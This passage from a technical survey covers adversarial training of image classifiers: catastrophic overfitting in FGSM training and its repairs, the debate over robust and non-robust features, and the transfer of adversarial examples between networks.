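In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between FGSM's direction and PGD's, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy against a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, so testing with that attack did not reveal the collapse.

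To see why training doesn't reverse the collapse, Pan compared the network's current weights with a running average of its recent weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Gradient descent on the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back. Once FGSM has stopped producing hard examples, the network is in effect training on clean images.

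The images closest to the boundary fail first. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to have small score margins on the clean image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of such images in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*. They divided each CIFAR-10 batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class, then doubled the perturbation limit to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the larger perturbations in the most confident group but was more likely to collapse when they were applied to the least confident group.

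In a second experiment with 32 groups, halving the budget for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 percentage points and PGD accuracy by 0.47 points. Most images in that group were already misclassified, so the result agrees with the evidence from friendly adversarial training that pushing hard images further past the boundary can do harm.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the network learns to rely on patterns in the perturbation instead of the image's content. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops this idea by comparing the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to respond to a hidden trigger.

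### A random start

Wong and colleagues made FGSM training work by adding a random starting point. They move each pixel by a random amount between −ε and +ε, compute the gradient there, take one sign step of size α, and clip the total change to the budget ε. They tested this on CIFAR-10 against a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, running 50 steps from each of ten random starts. To speed up training, all the networks in the table used a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic.

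| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

The failure at α = 16/255 helps explain why the random start works. The random start changes each pixel by between −8 and +8. If the attack then brightens a pixel by 8, the total change is between 0 and 16, and clipping reduces anything above 8 to 8. About half of such pixels end at the limit, and the rest are spread between 0 and 8. With a step of 16, every pixel ends at the limit, just as in plain FGSM, so training never includes smaller changes, which can be harmful when the loss surface is curved.

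An earlier random start, by Tramèr and colleagues, had a similar weakness. It moved each pixel by half the budget in a random direction and then took a step of the same size, so every pixel ended at its original value or at the limit. In ten MNIST runs with ε = 0.3, networks trained this way averaged 34.58% accuracy against PGD, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points. With Wong's version and a full step, the average was 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

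Wong and colleagues also checked that the robustness was not due to masked gradients. For small MNIST networks, they used an exact solver to determine whether any perturbation of up to 0.1 could cause an error. They proved that none could for 96.8% of images after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. The solver was too slow for larger perturbations or for CIFAR-10 networks.

Their best-known result is a CIFAR-10 network that reached 45% PGD accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with about 80 hours for Mądry's original method. Most of the speedup came from the faster training techniques. With the same techniques, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so replacing PGD with FGSM sped up training by a factor of less than three. PGD training also reached a higher final accuracy, as the table shows.

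On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255, FGSM training reached 43% accuracy against PGD attacks in 12 hours on four graphics cards. "Free" adversarial training took 52 hours to reach the same accuracy, or an estimated 39 hours with lower-precision arithmetic. This method trains on each batch several times and uses every backpropagation pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

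### Repairs after the random start

A random start makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially in longer training. A simple precaution is to test the network regularly with a short PGD attack and stop training as soon as accuracy against the attack drops. In Wong's experiment with plain FGSM, this gave 38.86% accuracy against PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended early.

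Gradient alignment (GradAlign), which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, adds a penalty when the input gradients at neighbouring points have different directions. In the example above, the gradient at t = 8 points the opposite way from the one at t = 0, so the penalty would be large. Training with this penalty makes the loss closer to linear within the budget, but comparing gradients during training takes a lot of computation.

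N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues, changes only the attack. It draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result, so the training examples vary more and can lie outside the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, reports that a few attacks lower the loss before any collapse is visible. Its method, AAER, adds a penalty that discourages these abnormal examples.

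SORA changes the size of the step according to how much the loss curves. Let g be the input gradient before the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after the step. The method computes

v = p·g′/‖g‖₁ and α* = α₀/(1 − v).

If the loss is linear, g′ equals g and v is 1, so there is no reason to stop early and SORA takes its maximum step of 2ε. If the loss is quadratic along the step and α₀ is the size of the step just taken, the loss peaks exactly at α*. In the example, v is −1 after a step of 8, so α* is 4, the point with the lowest margin.

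In practice, SORA fixes α₀ at 0.02 (about 5/255) and uses a running average of v from earlier batches. Training computes both gradients anyway, so this adds almost no computation. Each pixel then gets a random step between 0 and α*, which adds further variety.

Teymourian and colleagues also use the cosine similarity between g and g′ as a warning signal. In one run, the similarity began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

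On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step almost throughout, but on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting the step. Its accuracy on PathMNIST under AutoAttack was 35.54%, while N-FGSM and AAER collapsed to about 1.9%. Without the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy against ten PGD steps fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. The differences between methods were much smaller on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. Accuracy under AutoAttack there was 18.56% for SORA, 17.18% for AAER and 15.52% for N-FGSM.

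Zhao and colleagues used their findings about hard images to design a method that gives smaller perturbation budgets to images the network classifies less confidently. The budgets range from 4/255 for the least confident classifications to 12/255 for the most confident, and the method also adjusts the training labels of misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, it reached 59.33% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 55.20% for the stronger of two multi-step methods they tested. Similar PGD gains for GAIRAT and MAIL disappeared under AutoAttack, so this result alone doesn't establish that the method beats multi-step training.

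Pan keeps the attack unchanged but resets the network's weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. The training loss also penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images, which helps to keep the average robust. With plain FGSM, the average eventually drifts too, and resetting doesn't help. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. However, only one of the four runs with resets needed one, and four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

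### Accuracy, cost and tuning compared with PGD training

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared about twenty methods using the same networks, data and training length. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The accuracies are averages over three runs, and the AutoAttack column includes the standard deviation. NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information during training.

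| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 43 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 49 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 117 |

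Plain FGSM keeps some robustness here because the benchmark uses the version of each network with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, which can come from before a collapse. The single-step methods also use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the last row. PGD training with averaging is slightly more accurate than LIET and NuAT in both accuracy columns, but it takes more than twice as long. Pan's reset method reached 50.45% under the same protocol in about an hour, matching PGD training in roughly half the time.

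On harder datasets, some single-step methods slightly outperformed PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, which has smaller images than ImageNet, LIET reached 19.88% accuracy under AutoAttack after 191 minutes of training, compared with 19.77% after 476 minutes for PGD with averaging. The reset method reached 20.47%. GradAlign lost its speed advantage on this dataset, where it took about ten hours and reached only 17.87%. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the reset method reached 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for PGD.

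Pan is the first author of the benchmark and LIET, and the sole author of the reset method, so an independent replication would be valuable. Pan also chose the strength of the loss penalties separately for each dataset. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 11.2% to 27.15% across the settings tried, so choosing the best setting may account for some of the quarter-point lead over PGD.

Tuning matters even more for NuAT, which was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny ImageNet. Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings on every dataset and network. When they tuned rival methods for PathMNIST, they found either no settings that worked or settings that performed much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. The benchmark doesn't include SORA, so SORA's results aren't directly comparable with the PGD figures above.

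The training times don't include the time spent finding good settings. Two trial runs of NuAT on CIFAR-10 plus a final run would take 147 minutes, longer than a single run of PGD training.

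## What a network learns from adversarial examples with the wrong labels

In adversarial training, an adversarial example keeps its original label. If an attack alters a photograph of a cat until a network classifies it as a deer, the image is still labeled "cat", and training on it moves the network's boundary to correct the mistake. Labeling the image "deer", the class the attack aimed at, instead pairs that label with patterns the network treats as signs of a deer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained new networks on images with such target labels. Although a person would call most of the labels wrong, the new networks classified many ordinary images correctly.

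### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three cases:

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. In words, the label times the feature is positive on average, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
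- A useful feature is robust if E[min over δ ∈ S of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. The average must stay positive even after an attacker has lowered y·f as far as the budget allows on every input.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this test even for γ = 0, which means that the attacker can make the average negative.

For example, suppose x₁ averages +0.8 in the positive class and −0.8 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Another coordinate, x₂, averages +0.04 and −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If both are normally distributed, the sign of either one gives the right class 91% of the time, and after scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.8. An attack that moves each coordinate by 0.1 lowers the usefulness of x₁ only to 0.7, so x₁ is robust. The same attack lowers the usefulness of x₂ to −1.2, so x₂ is not robust.

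Ordinary training doesn't favour x₁ over x₂, because both predict the label equally well, but adversarial training does, because the attacker can reverse x₂. This case differs from Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, where the network is sensitive to a direction that carries little information about the class.

### Training on the attack's target labels

Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and picked a target class t for each training image. They altered each image with 100 PGD steps to make the network classify it as t, limiting the change to a Euclidean norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by about 2/255. They labelled the altered image t, trained a new network on these images alone, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

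In one version of the dataset, the targets were random. In the other, each class's target was the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". The table gives test accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
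| Random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baseline on Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of its 203 original classes are dogs. If those classes are equally large, answering "dog" every time would be right on 58% of images, although the altered labels used to train the new networks did not favour that answer.

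The two-coordinate example shows how a classifier can learn the right classes from wrong labels. Every example is attacked towards the other class with a budget of 0.1, and its label is then swapped. Among the examples now labelled positive, x₁ averages −0.7 and x₂ averages +0.06. The best linear classifier for these data gives x₁ a negative weight, which is wrong for ordinary inputs, and x₂ a positive weight, which is right. x₂ has more influence because its average is two standard deviations from zero, compared with 1.2 for x₁, so the classifier is right on 68% of ordinary inputs.

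Fixed targets are the stricter test, because training images that look like one class are consistently labelled as another. A network that learnt from the visible content would call ordinary cats "deer". On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%.

They also repeated the experiment with images made against an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations seldom change that network's answer, so they add little evidence for the target class. With fixed targets, the new network gave the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%, because it had learnt to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

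Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that correct labels can also mislead a network. If someone perturbs every cat towards "deer" but keeps the label "cat", a new network trained on these images can learn that the non-robust features of deer indicate a cat. It will then classify ordinary deer as cats. Nakkiran calculates, by symmetry with the fixed-target result, that this would shift the network's answers on 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. Rivas and Frank's fixed adversarial examples, unlike fresh ones, may have done harm in the same way.

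### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

If ordinary training picks up non-robust features because they predict the label, removing those features from the data should produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they started from another training image chosen at random and changed its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network had almost the same activations as it did for the original. They gave the rebuilt image the original's label. Patterns that barely affect this layer should stay roughly as they were in the random starting image, so they no longer predict the label.

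The table compares networks trained on the original and rebuilt images. Accuracies are percentages, and the budgets are Euclidean.

| Training method and images | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

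Rebuilding the images from an ordinary network's features gave no robustness, so the robustness came from the choice of features rather than the rebuilding. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps lowered the robust accuracy by no more than two points, so a weak attack probably doesn't explain the measured robustness.

But the network was far less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because the test images were unlike the rebuilt ones. For a version that started from random noise, accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary ones.

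The robustness also nearly vanishes against larger perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and tested with a max-norm budget of 8/255, which allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.7. Robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They conclude that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. Filtering the data once shows that the data affect robustness, but it is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

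### Bugs or features

Other researchers quickly scrutinised both experiments and disputed what the results meant. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, who had both been sceptical, each reimplemented the wrong-label experiment and got it to work.

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples teach a new network almost nothing about the true classes. His attack raises the target class's probability on one network while keeping the correct answer on ten others, trained from different random starting weights. This is meant to remove any pattern that all the networks would recognise as a sign of the target class. The attack fooled its intended network about 99% of the time but rarely fooled newly trained ones. Nakkiran then trained networks on these images with fixed target labels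 and measured the percentage of their answers that matched the true labels and the percentage that matched the shifted ones.

| Attack used to make the training images | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, max norm | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, Euclidean norm | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, Euclidean norm | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran calls such examples bugs because they exploit quirks of one trained network rather than patterns in the data. In his PGD experiments with max-norm perturbations, the new network learnt the shifted labels better than the true ones. This qualifies the original result, since it shows that non-robust features don't always outweigh the visible content.

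Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, altering pixels by 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

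An attack can change a network's predictions just as easily when the network has learnt nothing useful. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 towards their correct classes. This raised the accuracy of a simple untrained network from 8.56% to 99.56%, and that of a wide residual network trained on random labels from 10.21% to 100%. Evidence that an attack used useful features therefore comes from what a new network can learn from the attacked images, not from the attack's success.

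In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their claim was that some do, so removing the bugs from a network would not make it robust. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this claim, and he himself concluded that both kinds exist and that standard PGD finds features. (Engstrom and colleagues also argue that shared features help to explain why many adversarial examples fool more than one network.)

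Nakkiran raises a harder objection to the definition, arguing that any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all the data and differs only on inputs that never occur. Every dataset would then have useful, non-robust features, and we would learn nothing about the data from the definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh describes a related case in which a useful robust feature is contaminated by a useless non-robust one. The earlier score x₁ + 10x₂, in which x₂ averaged zero in both classes, is an example.

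Ilyas's group accepts that its definition allows such mixtures but argues that they can't explain the fixed-target result. An attack on x₁ + 10x₂ would mainly change the useless x₂, while x₁ would still indicate the original class. A network trained on the target labels would learn to associate x₁ with the wrong class, and what it learned about x₂ wouldn't help on ordinary inputs. It would fail on the test set, but the real networks did not. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition does.

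### How much of the accuracy comes from leaks

Goh's other objection applies when the target labels are chosen at random. Robust features are then unrelated to the labels at first, but the attack can add a small amount of the target class's robust features. In the two-coordinate example, x₁ starts uncorrelated with the random label. Moving it by 0.1 towards the target class creates a small correlation, which a new classifier can learn and apply to ordinary inputs.

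To measure this leakage, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) took ten robust features from a linear classifier and trained a new linear model on those features alone. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set with random targets and 6.81% with fixed targets. The second figure is below chance, as one would expect if the robust features pointed to the wrong classes. Goh compares the 23.5% with a full accuracy of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of the accuracy than he suggests. Ten linear features also give only a lower bound on leakage. Goh and the original researchers therefore consider the 43.7% from fixed targets better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3% from random ones.

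Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled, with its labels and the pixels unchanged. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled photographs of clothes, and a network trained on the photographs with those labels recognised 91.04% of MNIST digits.

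Wallace interprets these results as knowledge distillation, because each wrong label carries information about the network that produced it. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but say the new network learns the old one's features. A half-trained network might label a horse on green grass "frog", and a new network could learn from this that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which would help it recognize real frogs. They add that Nakkiran's images also had labels chosen by the attacked network, but a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. So the image must contain a pattern that predicts the class on ordinary data, in addition to having a label that matches the old network's answer.

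### Feature purification

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as preventing a network from relying on non-robust features. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) argues that adversarial training mostly keeps the features a network has already learnt and cleans a small part of each one.

One paper studies data in which each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. During ordinary training, a neuron learns to detect particular patterns but also picks up a little of very many others, which the paper calls a dense mixture. An ordinary input contains only a few of these patterns, so the mixture hardly affects the neuron. But an attacker can affect it by adding a tiny amount of every pattern in the mixture at once.

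Suppose there are 10,000 patterns at right angles to one another, and a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.005 on each of the others. An ordinary input contains 25 patterns, each with a strength of 0.2 and a random sign. The small weights on other patterns then change the neuron's response by about 0.005, compared with 0.2 for its own pattern. Adding 0.002 of every pattern, a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.2, raises the response by about 0.1, and the same perturbation affects every neuron that has these small weights. Without them, the response would rise by only 0.002, which a rectified linear unit with a suitable threshold can block.

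Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training on data of this kind gives two-layer networks nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training with a one-step attack removes the mixtures and makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size. They also prove that linear classifiers cannot achieve this, because they cannot block small signals.

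Their evidence for deep networks comes from comparing weights. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, first ordinarily and then adversarially, and found that most neurons' weights still pointed in a similar direction after adversarial training, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8 or more. ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%. But adversarial training started from the ordinary weights, which makes similar weights more likely. A cosine of 0.8 also allows a substantial change, since the part removed could be three-quarters as long as the part that remains.

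In both accounts, a network can become vulnerable while learning patterns that work on new data, so collecting more data may not help. They differ on why ordinary training produces a vulnerable network. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to predictive patterns in the data, which a robust network may have to give up, losing some accuracy. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a network can be both accurate and robust, but gradient descent on clean data doesn't find such a network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) may link the two accounts through its hypothesis that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with larger, robust ones.

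### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, is relevant to whether adversarial training drops features or cleans them. Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that adversarial training reduced superposition in both toy models and a ResNet-18. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the reduction to dropped features, since a network with fewer features needs less superposition. On synthetic data with known features, adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust ones. This result fits Ilyas's account better than purification, but only for data in which robust and non-robust features were separate from the start.

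Crawford and colleagues tried to sort individual adversarial examples into bugs and features. They trained four more networks with the same design as the attacked one and measured how much an attack changed their average output. They then divided this change by the usual difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the other networks also assign the image to the new class, and a value near 0 indicates a bug.

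On CIFAR-10, many of the successful examples from weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed features. The two kinds also responded differently to small crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255 kept their target label. Only 3.9% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the original label. Adversarial training protected against both bugs and changes to features, which attacks could make reliably only at about 32/255.

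This supports the view that both kinds of adversarial example are common. However, the measure counts anything similar networks share as a feature of the data, even though what they share could be a flaw. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on similar networks learning similar boundaries. They also think examples lie on a spectrum between the two kinds.

Non-robust features may also cause errors on images that nobody has attacked. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet images. Only the ordinary network classified 10.00% of the images correctly, and only the adversarially trained network classified another 4.28% correctly. Removing fine detail from this second group let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly. Transplanting the fine detail to other images produced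 the same wrong prediction in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail misled the network only in combination with the rest of the image.

These figures call for some caution, because any two networks will disagree on some images. The selected images were also ones the ordinary network had misclassified, so its accuracy on them started at 0% and no alteration could lower it. Still, the result suggests that a pattern that predicts the class on average can indicate the wrong class for a particular image, and that a network less sensitive to the pattern will sometimes do better.

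## Whether adversarial examples transfer between networks

An adversarial example made to fool one network transfers if it also fools another. This is surprising because the attack follows only the first network's gradients. Transfer lets an attacker fool a model they cannot inspect by training a substitute and attacking that. It also matters for training, because an example that fools many networks can expose an error in any of them, while one that exploits a single network's quirks may teach others little.

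### Degrees of transfer

The two networks may differ only in their random starting weights, or also in their training images, architecture or training method. A loose test of transfer accepts any wrong answer from the other network, while a strict test requires the same wrong answer. For example, if one network classifies an altered 3 as an 8, the strict test requires the other to classify it as an 8 too.

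A white-box attack uses the target model's own gradients, while a black-box attack has no access to them. Transferring adversarial examples from another network is one kind of black-box attack.

Published transfer figures also measure different things. Some are the second network's error rate on all the altered images, including those it would have misclassified anyway. If a network misclassifies 22% of ordinary images and 44% of transferred examples, the attack accounts for only about half of the errors. Other figures are transfer rates, which measure the second network's errors only on images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and that the first network misclassified after it.

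### Networks with no training images in common

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained small networks on each. The first network trained on the first half. The second had the same layer sizes but trained on the other half, and the third trained on the first half but had different layer sizes. The table shows the networks' error rates, in percent, on test digits altered to fool the first network. The sizes of the alterations are standard deviations per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

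| Change to the digits | Size | Same half, different layer sizes | Other half, same layer sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Smallest adversarial change found | 0.062 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial change, enlarged | 0.1 | 98 | 43 |

The smallest adversarial changes rarely fooled the network trained on the other half of the dataset, although they caused more than twice as many errors as noise did. Enlarging these changes raised that network's error rate to 43%, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. Adversarial examples therefore don't depend entirely on one set of training images. But both halves came from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples transfer between networks trained on data from different sources.

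The results also depended on which network was attacked. Across all four pairings of networks that shared no training images, enlarged examples caused error rates of 22% to 50%.

### Why larger perturbations transfer better

A minimal attack stops just past the boundary of the network it attacks. Suppose this network's boundary is 0.06 from the original image in the direction of the attack, and another network's is 0.08 away. The minimal example fools only the first network, but moving the image by 0.1 in the same direction fools both.

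In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance from MNIST inputs to networks' decision boundaries. For one fully connected network, the average Euclidean distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64. In the same direction, the boundary of a second fully connected network was on average 0.32 nearer or further. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum needed to fool the first network would therefore often fool both. In their attacks, they used longer perturbations, of length 5.

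They also compared the decision boundaries of logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, moving from an image in an adversarial direction, towards the nearest test image of another class, or towards a random input. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image. The main exception was in adversarial directions computed for the support vector machine.

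Perturbation size also helps explain why early experiments on ImageNet found little transfer. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, chose 10,000 images that eight convolutional networks all classified correctly, and increased each perturbation only until it fooled the attacked network. Of the examples made with gradient signs against VGG-16, 29% also fooled VGG-19, a slightly deeper network of the same design. Between two separately trained copies of GoogLeNet, 14% transferred in one direction and 13% in the other. Of the examples made against the 101-layer ResNet, 12% fooled the 50-layer version, and 8% transferred the other way.

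Perturbations that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign transferred less often. Rozsa and colleagues suggested that taking the sign also makes large changes to pixels that hardly matter to the attacked network, and that some of these changes affect other networks. Examples made against the most accurate networks generally transferred best, probably because fooling those networks required larger perturbations. Rozsa and colleagues concluded that transfer was at most a moderate security threat.

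Transfer on ImageNet was stronger with a fixed, larger perturbation size. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports results for one-step attacks of size 16/256, aimed at the class to which the attacked network gave the lowest probability. An ordinary Inception v3 network misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 43.8% of images altered to fool Inception v4, and 69.6% of images altered to fool Inception v3 itself, so many examples did not transfer even at this size.

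### Similar linear weights

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute both adversarial examples and their transfer to the near-linearity of networks. They suggest that networks trained for the same task all resemble one linear classifier, which learns similar weights from different samples of the data. A perturbation that works against one set of weights would then also work against similar weights.

The earlier classifier, with 1,000 weights of ±0.01 and a score of 2, shows how similar two classifiers' weights must be for an adversarial example to transfer. A second classifier might have weights of the same size and give the image the same score, but share only 80% of the first's signs. An FGSM perturbation of 0.25 made against the first classifier then lowers the second's score through 800 inputs and raises it through 200. The net fall is 600 × 0.0025, or 1.5, so the score stays positive and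 the example doesn't transfer. With a perturbation of 0.4, the score falls by 2.4 and the example transfers. For these scores and weight sizes, a perturbation of 0.25 transfers if the classifiers agree on more than 90% of the signs, and one of 0.4 transfers if they agree on more than 75%.

This account predicts that different models will often make the same mistake, even when one is linear and the other is a deep network. Goodfellow's group generated adversarial digits to fool a deep maxout network, then tested them on a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. If their wrong answers were spread evenly and independently over the other nine digits, the models would agree about 11% of the time.

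A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network on 54.3% of the examples both misclassified. The RBF network is much less linear, so the lower figure fits the explanation that linearity causes transfer. But 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected by chance, and some of the agreement may come from certain digits looking alike. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier on 53.6% of shared errors, which Goodfellow and colleagues take as a sign that it too behaves partly linearly. They claim only that linearity is a major cause of transfer.

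Results from Szegedy and colleagues also support a connection between linear and deep models. Examples made against a linear classifier with very strong weight decay caused 48.1% error on a network with two hidden layers. These examples required a fairly large distortion of 0.14, but random noise more than twice that size caused only 5% error.

Tramèr and colleagues also made perturbations without attacking any model. They averaged the images of 3s and the images of 7s, then shifted each digit towards the other class along the difference between the two averages. The shift had a Euclidean length of 4 and sometimes left a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still easily read the original. The table shows accuracy in percent.

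| Model | Original digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 |

Moving inputs along a direction computed from the data alone can therefore fool several kinds of model. The convolutional network was much more resistant than the others, which suggests that the linear account fits less well for convolutional networks, the kind usually used for images.

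### Shared subspaces

Adversarial examples may also transfer because each network has many adversarial directions and shares some of them with other networks. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the number of adversarial directions a network has by searching for perturbations at right angles to one another, each of which fools the network.

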